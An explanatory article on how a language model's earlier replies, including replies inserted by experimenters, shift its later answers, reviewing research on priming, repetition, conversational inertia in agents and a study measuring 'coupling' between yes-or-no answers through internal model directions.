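# In-context commitment effects: how a language model's earlier outputs steer its later conversational behavior

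## How a language model reads its own earlier replies

An in-context commitment effect is a change in a language model's later replies that occurs because earlier replies in the conversation are, or appear to be, its own. It is one kind of own-output effect, which is any change in a model's later output caused by the presence of its earlier output. A chatbot that has called a hot dog a sandwich may be more likely to call a taco one. After refusing one request, it may also refuse another that it would have granted in a fresh conversation. If these effects are large, an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the conversation, and the order of a user's requests affects the replies.

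Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and the chatbot answers "Yes". The user then asks whether a taco is a sandwich.

### From the first question to "Yes"

The chatbot runs on a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. Capitalization and spacing can change the token, so "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

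A language model replies by continuing the text it is given, called the context. In most chatbots, the context includes a system prompt, an opening instruction from the developer that sets the task and tone, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Software joins the system prompt and the user's question into a single sequence, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, lists the common roles as system, user and assistant (the model). The sequence usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

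The model then generates its reply one token at a time. The network turns the tokens of the context into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the phrase "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent.

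The software picks a token by a weighted draw from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces a token that ends the reply. Developers can shift the draw toward the most likely tokens by lowering a setting called temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44 to 59 percent, and at 0.1 it reaches 95 percent. So a generated reply consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a high probability. From the second token of any reply, the model is reading its own output, and in a conversation it also reads its replies from earlier turns.

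### What reaches the second question

The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change between the two questions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes the context and the activations (the temporary values the network computes as it runs), and that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is gone when the conversation ends.

The "Yes" about hot dogs therefore has to reach the taco question some other way, mainly as text. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a system that by default keeps no memory between requests, so the developer resends the whole conversation each time. A newer option has Anthropic store the history instead. When the model begins to answer the taco question, its context contains the system prompt, the hot-dog question, the word "Yes" in an assistant turn, the taco question,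 and the marker for a new reply.

That list may be missing the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and developers often remove it from later turns. OpenAI's guide to the conversation format of its open-weight gpt-oss models gives an example in which the model reasons briefly about 2 + 2 and answers 4. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the new context contains the first question and answer but not the reasoning. OpenAI makes an exception when the model is using outside tools in the middle of its reasoning. In an ordinary chat with such a model, then, the context may contain the verdict on hot dogs without the reasoning behind it. To defend the verdict, the model would then have to reconstruct that reasoning from the verdict itself.

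Earlier replies also reach the model by a second route, which carries the same information. For every token it processes, the network computes vectors called keys and values and stores them in the key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the stored values. This operation, called attention, lets the word "Yes" influence a prediction many tokens later. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that later tokens never alter the stored vectors for an earlier one, which is why the software can reuse them.

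The cache holds the results of the network's processing of the text, which can be far richer than the text looks on the page. It isn't a private memory of what the model "really meant" by its first answer, because the weights and the tokens up to each position completely determine the vectors stored there. If the software deletes the cache and runs the same text through the same network, it gets the same vectors back, apart from rounding. If the developer has removed the reasoning that came before "Yes", the old vectors for "Yes" no longer fit the new context, and the software has to recompute them from the shortened text.

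Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one request. Role markers and hidden reasoning use up part of it. Once an application cuts or summarises an old reply to make room, the original wording can no longer directly affect later replies.

Text in the context window can still change a model's behaviour a good deal without changing its weights. Through in-context learning, a model gets better at a task or takes up a pattern because of material in its context. The standard case is a prompt with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still help, because their main benefit seems to be to show the task and the format of the answer. The hot dog example therefore calls for caution, since a one-word "Yes" may lead the model to answer the taco question in one word. The model's earlier output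 would then have affected the format of its answer without affecting what it counts as a sandwich.

### Replies that the model did not write

To find out whether the first "Yes" matters, an experimenter needs to compare it with a first "No". Waiting for the model to say "No" by itself is slow, and the conversations where it does so may differ in other ways. Experimenters usually solve this with an inserted reply, which is text they write and place in the model's turn. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. An inserted reply sits between the same markers, at the same point in the sequence, as a reply the model generated, and the markers label the turn as the assistant's regardless of who wrote it.

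An inserted reply differs from a prefill in the strict sense, which is the beginning of a reply that the model has yet to finish. Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and requests to later ones fail with an error. Complete assistant messages further back in the conversation remain open to developers on current models, so experiments with inserted replies do not depend on old ones. (Many researchers use "prefill" for both.)

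The method can be very exact with short answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, so that the two conversations differed in a single token. If an inserted "Yes" and a generated "Yes" produce the same sequence of tokens, the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next, because the tokens carry no record of who wrote them. When inserted and generated replies have different effects, the text must differ, whether in wording, in missing reasoning, or in how well the reply fits what came before it.

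Text inserted by an experimenter is often less probable under the model than text the model wrote itself. If a model answers the hot dog question "Yes" with 95 percent probability, an inserted "No" creates a conversation that would occur naturally at most 5 percent of the time. A paragraph by another author can contain dozens of tokens that the model would rarely generate.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat-trained models answer the same twenty prompts, then had each model read every other model's answers as if they were its own. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Each of the five was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The gap was close to zero in models of about two billion parameters and clear in those of about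 seventy billion. They also tested versions of two large models from before chat training and found essentially no gap in either, so the gap is not simply a feature of predicting text. The tested models are well behind current ones and the prompts were simple, but the result is still reason to suspect that a model continuing an inserted reply may be in an unusual state.

Part of the reason may lie in the user's question, before any reply begins. The chat-trained Llama model that G. and Lindsey studied kept choosing the same few foods when asked to think of one and explain why it was interesting, far more than the untuned version did. The stored vectors for the user's words apparently already leaned towards one answer. G. and Lindsey then wrote the opening of an answer about a different food and asked the model whether someone else had begun its reply. It usually reported correctly that someone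 had. When they overwrote the stored vectors for the user's message with vectors from a prompt asking for the inserted food, the model stopped reporting the insertion. So an inserted reply can conflict with a plan still stored in the context.

Some newer models can also partly tell inserted text from their own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of inserted passages that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Findings from inserted replies should therefore apply best to ordinary conversations when the inserted text is short and is something the model might well have written.

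### Measuring a shift

Suppose the model answers "Yes" about tacos with 50 percent probability after an inserted "No" about hot dogs, and with 60 percent probability after an inserted "Yes". That is a shift of ten percentage points, but most of the experiments report such shifts in log-odds.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 60 percent gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

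log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

An even chance has log-odds of zero, and a negative value means that "No" is the more likely answer. The probability is *e* raised to the power of the log-odds, divided by one plus that same number. For log-odds of 0.4, *e* to the power 0.4 is about 1.49, so the probability is about 1.49 / 2.49, or 60 percent.

The log-odds scale suits language models because it is close to the one on which they compute. At a temperature of 1, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exactly the difference between their scores. Log-odds also keep effects visible when a model is already confident. An increase of 0.4 in log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 60, but it raises 90 percent only to 93 and 99 percent to about 99.3. Someone who looked only at percentages might conclude that earlier text has no effect on confident answers. However, a sizable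 shift in log-odds may leave the answer that a user sees unchanged.

### Keeping to a position, or continuing a text

An earlier reply can also be a refusal, in which the model declines to do what the user asked, or it can display a persona, the character and manner that a model's replies present. A persona may come from training or from an instruction. One of Hugging Face's sample system prompts tells a chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate, and the model's reply includes "Matey" and "me hearties". Once that reply is in the context, the context contains both the instruction to talk like a pirate and an example of the assistant doing so.

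A model's earlier output may change its later output because the model is keeping to a position, or only because it is continuing a text. A model that is keeping to a position gives its own "Yes" a weight that it would not give the same word from the user. Continuing a text requires no attachment to a position. In the writing that models learn from, a speaker who applies the word "sandwich" loosely in one line tends to do so in the next, and a good predictor will continue that pattern for any speaker.

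G. and Lindsey make a similar distinction. On one view, which they trace to the pseudonymous writer Janus, a language model is a simulator that can run many characters, and training selects the helpful assistant from among them. They contrast this with what they call enaction, in which the model treats the assistant's words as its own actions, which will come back to it as input. They interpret their entropy results as a sign that models move towards enaction. But a model can be more certain about familiar text without keeping its later replies consistent with that text's claims, and G. and Lindsey don't rule out that training on assistant replies simply makes the model more confident in that role.

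A model that keeps to its earlier positions and one that does not both work only by predicting tokens, so the mechanism alone cannot show which kind a given model is. An experiment can distinguish them by keeping the earlier words the same and varying who appears to have written them. The distinction between commitment and priming is based on this comparison.

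## Telling commitment apart from repetition, priming and a common cause

If a chatbot calls a hot dog a sandwich and then calls a taco one, there are at least four possible reasons its answers agree. The model may be copying the wording or layout of its earlier reply, so that having written "Yes" once makes it more likely to write "Yes" again, whatever the question. The meaning of the earlier reply may have primed the later one. Neither copying nor priming depends on who wrote the earlier reply. The answers may also have a common cause, such as a loose idea of sandwiches that the model learned in training and would have applied to tacos in a fresh conversation. Or there may be a commitment effect, in which the first "Yes" affects the later answer because it is, or appears to be, the model's own.

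Several of these explanations can be true of the same conversation. They predict different results when an experimenter deletes the earlier reply, reverses it, or attributes the same words to another speaker.

| Explanation | Delete the earlier reply | Reverse it | Attribute it to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of form | The resemblance disappears | The later reply follows the new wording | No change |
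| Priming by content | The shift disappears | The later reply shifts towards the new content | No change |
| Common cause | No change | No change | No change |
| Commitment | The shift disappears | The later reply shifts towards the new position | The shift shrinks or disappears |

Deleting or reversing the reply therefore tests for a common cause, but only changing its author separates commitment from copying and priming. To detect copying, an experimenter can word the second question so that a consistent answer uses a different word from the first. Suppose a model has answered "Yes" to "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and is then asked "Is it wrong to call a taco a sandwich?" A model that copies the form of its first answer will tend to say "Yes" again, while one influenced by its meaning will tend to say "No".

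### How a common cause imitates commitment

Suppose a researcher studies chat logs to find out whether one refusal leads to another. Half of the conversations concern sensitive topics, and the model refuses each request in them with 40 percent probability. In the other half, the probability is 2 percent. Turns within a conversation are independent, so refusing the first request doesn't affect whether the model refuses the second.

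Out of 10,000 conversations, 5,000 are sensitive and 5,000 are ordinary. The model refuses the first request in 2,000 of the sensitive ones and 100 of the ordinary ones, which makes 2,100. Among these it also refuses the second request in 800 sensitive conversations (40 percent of 2,000) and 2 ordinary ones (2 percent of 100):

802 / 2,100 = 38 percent

The model grants the first request in the other 3,000 sensitive and 4,900 ordinary conversations, 7,900 in all. It then refuses the second request in 1,200 and 98 of them:

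1,298 / 7,900 = 16 percent

A refusal is more than twice as likely after another refusal as after a granted request, a gap of about 1.1 in log-odds, even though no refusal affected another. The first refusal is only evidence that the topic is sensitive. Of the conversations that open with a refusal, 95 percent are on sensitive topics, compared with 38 percent of the rest.

If the researcher looked only at the sensitive conversations, the gap would vanish, because the model refuses 40 percent of second requests there whatever it did before. But real topics vary in sensitivity by degree, so sorting them into a few groups will usually remove only part of the gap. A safer method is to insert the first reply into each conversation, choosing between a refusal and a helpful answer by coin toss. In this example, the model would then refuse 21 percent of second requests after either kind of reply.

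Economists have the same problem with employment records, since people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) separates true state dependence, where the experience itself changes a person's prospects, from spurious state dependence, where people differed all along. Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns. If each person draws from an urn with its own fixed mix of red and black balls and puts the ball back each time, past draws predict future ones without changing them, because the mix is a common cause of both. If everyone starts with identical urns but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn, past draws change future ones, as in an own-output effect.

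Heckman added a case in which some of the balls are replaced at random after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Past draws then still predict future ones, but less and less as time passes. A conversation whose topic wanders would behave the same way, so a correlation between replies that fades over several turns doesn't show that earlier replies had an effect that wore off. In his data on married women's employment, past work still mattered for women beyond childbearing age after he adjusted for differences between the women. Estimates that adjusted poorly for those differences greatly exaggerated the importance of past work.

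Psychologists overlooked a common cause for about fifty years in a standard experiment on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that ratings are noisy. A person who gives two items the same score probably likes one slightly better, and will tend to choose it and score it higher next time, even if choosing changed nothing.

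Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and reproduced the classic result. They reviewed several remedies. In one, people choose blindly, so the choice can't reveal what they like. In another, a control group rates the items twice before choosing, which measures how much the ratings spread apart without the influence of a choice. Across four studies with such controls, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier survey of the usual experiments.

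Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, although part of the result can be recovered. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw in the earlier experiments and found an effect size of 0.40. So choosing does seem to change people's preferences, by roughly two thirds as much as the uncorrected experiments suggested.

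### Deleting a model's earlier replies

An experimenter can take a finished conversation with a language model, remove the model's earlier replies and generate the final one again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again. If the earlier replies had no influence, the new final answers should have been about as good as the originals.

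Replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations with five models. The small average gain combines a rise of 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions with a fall of 0.133 on programming, where a model presumably needs to see the code it has already written. The shorter context did not cause the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores improved by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one.

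They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On average, 58 percent of these replacements made no difference to the final score, 32 percent improved it and 11 percent lowered it. The improvements are probably somewhat inflated, because these conversations were chosen for having gone badly, so any randomness in the model will look like improvement on a second run. There was some randomness, since only 43 of 60 replacements with large effects gave a result in the same direction three times out of three. The average over all 2,973 conversations doesn't have this problem.

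In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) blanked out all the chatbots' earlier replies in recorded chats with real users. This lowered the quality of new replies only modestly, and replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. In one chat, the user had received code for a data-analysis method called UMAP and later asked for code for another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance measure that didn't belong in the new program when the old code was in its context, but wrote the program correctly when the old code was removed.

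That bug is an own-output effect if the model wrote the old code, but it might well have appeared even if the user had pasted the code in. Deleting the old code can't show whether commitment caused the bug, because it removes copying, priming and any commitment at once.

### Copying without commitment

Language models that always pick the most likely next token can get stuck repeating the same sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this in a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens, and further repetitions raised the probabilities again until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. The loops are hard to leave because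 each repetition makes the next one more likely.

They found the same effect with "sentences" made of randomly chosen tokens. Such a string expresses no position that a model could keep to, and the text had no speakers, so the effect can't have depended on ownership. The model was tiny by current standards, but *LoopGuard* (2026) describes repetition loops as persistent in models of varying sizes.

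Induction heads are probably part of the mechanism behind repetition. These attention components find an earlier occurrence of the current words in the context and raise the probability of whatever followed them. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls these heads crucial for learning from examples in a prompt, so suppressing them to prevent repetition could damage that ability. Researchers have not settled why models repeat themselves so much more than people do. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two rival explanations, repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network.

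Xu and colleagues also found that self-reinforcement is usually stronger for sentences with a high initial probability under the model. A model's own sentences usually have a high probability, so it may copy its own text more than another writer's without any commitment to it. In an experiment that compares a paragraph by the model with one by somebody else, this could look like a commitment effect.

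It is also hard to separate copying of form from priming by content. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven models a sentence built like "The woman gave the man the book" or like "The woman gave the book to the man", and had them complete a new one. The models used the matching construction more often than they did with no first sentence or with one of a different kind. The effect was stronger when the new sentence was about a person from the first. Completions that matched in grammar also shared more words and more meaning with the first sentence. These effects appeared in models without chat training, on plain text with no assistant turns.

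### Conversational inertia

In a chat, a model is more likely to copy the structure of its last reply, or to retry something that has just failed, than to repeat the same sentence fifty times. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied this in agents, language models that act step by step in an environment such as a maze or an online shop. Each action goes into the context along with the environment's response, so the context looks much like a prompt with solved examples. Wan and colleagues argue that the model treats its own past actions as examples to imitate, good or bad, and they call this tendency conversational inertia.

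Their first evidence comes from the model's attention weights. When an agent wrote a token, it gave unusually high weight to tokens at around the same position in its previous replies, so the tenth token of a new reply attended strongly to tokens around the tenth position in earlier ones. This pattern appears as diagonal lines on a chart of the weights. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the environment's messages stayed about the same.

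Wan and colleagues then varied how much history the agents could see. One version kept everything and another kept only the last six rounds. A "clipped" version let the history grow to twelve rounds, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. The last version cut the history in the same way but added a written summary of what it removed. These are the average scores over eight environments, out of 100:

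| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped | Clipped with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

All three models did worst overall with the full history, although it contained the most information. Summaries did not improve the average, which suggests that their usual benefit comes mostly from removing the old text. But GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history in a simulated household and a simulated shop.

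A test in the maze came closer to isolating the agent's actions. Wan and colleagues started every run from the same position but inserted a history of either four efficient moves (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). After the loop, agents that saw the last six rounds scored 3.1, while agents with a clipped history scored 32.8. The inserted moves drop out of a six-round history almost at once, but it seems that by then the agent had imitated them and its own new moves kept the pattern going.

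They also trained models to resist inertia. For the same situation, they generated one action from a long history and another from a short one, then trained the model to prefer the short-history action. Diagonal attention fell by more than 10 percent, and Qwen3-8B's score with a clipped history rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points with a clipped history and lost 0.4 with a full one.

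Wan and colleagues don't claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor scores. Cutting the history removes both the agent's replies and the environment's messages, so comparing long and short contexts doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's replies. The two openings in the maze also pass through different squares, which may have given the agent different information.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) controlled the history more closely. Its models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and the experimenters rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong. By turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were right, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, including in larger models. Models that reasoned before answering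 were unaffected by earlier mistakes. Wan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so current models, many of which reason before they act, may show less inertia than those results suggest.

Imitation alone can explain both sets of results. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will follow a record full of errors with more errors. Neither team changed the apparent author of the earlier text to test whether attributing it to the model had an additional effect.

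### Controls for a commitment effect

A study needs a cold baseline, which is the model's answer to the second question in a fresh conversation. If the model says "Yes" about tacos just as often there, its first answer made no difference. A cold baseline isn't enough, because having any earlier conversation can change the answers. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models judge code, online comments and meals, either cold or after a run of verdicts that were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly split. Even the evenly split histories shifted the verdicts. To measure the effect of a particular first answer, a study should therefore compare the model's second answers in two conversations with different first answers.

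The experimenter also has to separate the effect of the first answer from the effect of whatever in the model or the topic produced it. One way is to insert a randomly chosen first reply. Another is to let the model answer freely, then hide that answer before asking again. Any agreement that remains must have a common cause, because the model can't see its first answer. The human experiment where people rate everything twice before choosing works in much the same way.

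To test for commitment, the study has to vary whether the earlier answer comes from the model or the user. Suppose an answer about hot dogs is inserted as the model's own, and the model then says "Yes" about tacos 60 percent of the time after a "Yes" and 50 percent after a "No". When the user gives the hot dog answer instead, the figures are 58 and 51. Copying or priming would then account for seven points of the original ten-point gap, and commitment for the other three. But chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could widen the seven-point gap and make the commitment effect look smaller than it is.

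In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read arguments against answers they had given. Some prompts presented the argument anonymously, and others added that the model had produced it in an earlier session. Models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the prompt included this claim, and the rate rose for every model. Since the argument was the same in both cases, copying and ordinary priming can't explain the difference. The claim of authorship came from the user, however, and a reply in the model's own turn may have a different effect.

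Finally, a study needs an unrelated first turn. A model that has just said "Yes" to "Is Paris in France?" has taken no position on what counts as a sandwich. If it is then as likely to accept tacos as it is after saying "Yes" about hot dogs, it is repeating a word or a habit of agreeing. The unrelated turn should be at least as long as the one it replaces. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that related experiments lack this comparison. In refusal experiments, the equivalent is a first refusal on a subject unrelated to the later request.

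## How one yes-or-no answer changes the next

Armstrong inserted one-word answers to measure how a model's answer to one question shifts its answer to another question about the same subject.

The 120 subjects fall into four groups of 30: activities, foods, animals, and social groups such as politicians and nurses. Each group has six questions. The questions about chess are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Six questions make 15 pairs, and asking each pair in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total.

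Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Nineteen had chat training and three were base models without it. In the main test, the system prompt told the model that it was a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey and should answer each question with Yes or No. Armstrong asked the first question, inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, asked the second question, and recorded the probability of each answer. Half of the runs used a system prompt that listed the answer words in the opposite order, in case the model favoured whichever came first.

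Because the two versions of each conversation were identical except for the inserted word, a common cause can't explain a difference between them.

### Coupling

Armstrong calls the difference between the two versions the coupling of the pair:

coupling = (log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "Yes") − (log-odds of a second "Yes" after a first "No")

Suppose the log-odds that a model calls chess a game are +0.4 after it has called chess a sport, and −0.4 after it has denied that chess is a sport. The coupling is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The model then says "Yes" to the game question about 60 percent of the time in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

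With positive coupling, a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely. With negative coupling, it makes a second "Yes" less likely.

In 21 of the 22 models, reversing the first answer changed the probability that the second answer was "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, ignoring direction. The average change was 71 points in the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, which was one of the two smallest. For every pair in the test set, a first "Yes" from this model made a second "Yes" more likely. After calling a food a fruit, it was more likely to call the same food a vegetable, and also more likely to call it a nut. It seems much more likely that the model was copying its earlier "Yes" than answering consistently about the food.

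### Why the sign is hard to interpret

Two "Yes" answers can express conflicting views. Someone who says that a tomato is a fruit will often mean that it isn't a vegetable, and someone who thinks most bankers are overpaid may be less inclined to call them respected. A model that keeps to its position should show negative coupling on pairs like these, and positive coupling on pairs like "Are most nurses honest?" and "Are most nurses trustworthy?" Armstrong did not sort the pairs by whether their contents agree, so the percentage of pairs with positive coupling does not measure consistency.

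Most pairs had positive coupling in all three base models (63, 74 and 93 percent), but fewer than half did in 15 of the 19 chat-trained models. For Mistral-7B, the share was 93 percent in the base version and 48 percent in the chat-trained version. Base models could be copying the word "Yes" while chat-trained models respond to what the questions mean, but these percentages don't establish that.

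That can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat-trained model, only 12 percent of pairs had positive coupling. Five of the six questions about social groups ask whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, or concerned for the public good, so answering yes to any of them compliments the group. Pairs of these five questions make up about a sixth of the whole set. Even if they included every pair with positive coupling, some of them would still have negative coupling. So in some cases, giving a group one compliment must have made the model less likely to give it another.

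Question order can have a similar effect in opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* distinguishes contrast effects, where the order of two questions makes the answers differ more, from assimilation effects, where it makes them more alike. In a 2003 poll that showed a contrast effect, 37 percent of Americans favoured legal agreements giving gay couples the rights of married couples, but 45 percent did when the question came straight after one about same-sex marriage. In a 2008 poll that showed an assimilation effect, 66 percent said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81 percent did when first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans.

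These polls compare people who have heard an earlier question with people who haven't. They don't measure coupling, because pollsters can't assign people their first answers, and the earlier question alone may change how people think about the next one. In another Pew experiment, 88 percent of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country just after rating George W. Bush's performance as president, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Pew Research Center classes this as a contrast effect, although disapproving of the president is consistent with being dissatisfied with the country.

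Armstrong's models also responded to their instructions. Six of them repeated the test with a system prompt that described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, and again as survey respondents who answered True or False to statements. These are the percentages of pairs with positive coupling:

| Model | Survey, Yes or No | Assistant, Yes or No | Survey, True or False |
|---|---|---|---|
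| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12 | 81 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 33 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 59 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 46 | 33 |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the role in the system prompt from survey respondent to assistant raised the share of positive pairs from 12 to 81 percent, with the same questions, inserted answers and weights. The change was much smaller in the other models. Armstrong doesn't establish why the effect is so large in this one. Perhaps the survey respondent role leads the model to produce a mixture of answers, so that one "Yes" makes the next less likely, but nobody has tested this. A coupling measured under one system prompt may therefore have the opposite sign under another.

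### The commitment direction

The two conversations differ in one token, so the effect on the second answer has to pass through the values that the network computes from that token. For each token it processes, the network keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Armstrong recorded this list at the inserted "Yes" and at the inserted "No", then subtracted one from the other:

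commitment direction = state at "Yes" − state at "No"

A real model's state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. If the state is (5, 2) at "Yes" and (1, 4) at "No", the commitment direction is the difference, (4, −2). Each question has its own direction in each layer. The second question comes later in the context, so it can't affect the first question's direction.

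Armstrong then compared the directions of the two questions in each pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a "Yes" about whether chess is a sport changes the network's state in nearly the same direction as a "Yes" about whether it is a game, the similarity is close to 1.

Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling, which is 1 when the pairs rank in the same order on both, ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and was generally higher in larger ones. Armstrong chose the layer for this comparison using half of the subjects and calculated the correlations on the other half, so the choice of layer could not have inflated them.

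Two questions might have similar directions only because their wording is similar. After Armstrong adjusted for the similarity of the questions' text and of the network's states just before the answer, correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained. Networks of the same design with random weights mostly gave correlations near zero.

The prediction works best on second questions that a model already answers confidently, where it matters least to a user because an earlier answer is less likely to change the response. Among chat-trained models, the average correlation was 0.75 for second questions that a model answered with at least 99 percent confidence when asked them alone, and 0.53 for those it answered with less than 90 percent confidence.

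### Removing the shared direction

The directions for different questions have much in common. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction for each layer, then removed it from a range of layers while the model processed the conversation. Removing the direction means replacing the part of the state that lies along it with that part's average value in ordinary Wikipedia text. Suppose the shared direction in the two-number example runs along the first number, whose average value is 2. The states (5, 2) and (1, 4) then become (2, 2) and (2, 4), which no longer differ in the first number.

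After this change, at most 17 percent of the coupling remained in any model, even when Armstrong grouped the questions by the model's confidence. To check whether removing any direction would have the same effect, Armstrong also removed a random one from the same layers of the chat-trained models. This left 93 to 106 percent of the coupling in 17 of the 19 models, and 75 and 87 percent in the two smallest Qwen2.5 models.

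The conversations differ only at the inserted answer, so some difference in the network's state there must cause the effect. A single direction accounts for nearly all of it, and the same direction works for questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians, though neither result was inevitable.

The sign of the coupling seems to depend mostly on the second question. Armstrong took the conversations with an inserted "No", moved the network's state a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards "Yes", and recorded how the second answer changed. In two of the base models, this push made a second "Yes" more likely for every question. In the third, it made a second "Yes" less likely for 21 percent of questions. The same reversal occurred for 14 to 49 percent of questions in the chat-trained versions of the three models, and for 96 percent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The push's effect on a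 question's answer predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models where Armstrong measured it. How far the first answer had moved the state along the shared direction predicted very little.

This is some evidence against the idea that the models are defending a position. A speaker with a settled view of chess should be more willing to call it a hobby after some "Yes" answers and less willing after others, depending on the earlier question. If the second question largely determines the direction of the effect, many different "Yes" answers push the hobby question the same way. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a second question's responses after other first questions only moderately predicted its coupling with a given first question (correlations of 0.17 to 0.71), so the content of the first question may matter too.

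Armstrong also looked for the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that pass the effect on to the second answer. Armstrong copied the outputs of selected heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measured how much of the coupling this reproduced. In the base models and the three smallest chat-trained ones, copying the ten most important heads reproduced all of it. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, it reproduced 28 to 40 percent, so more of the network was involved.

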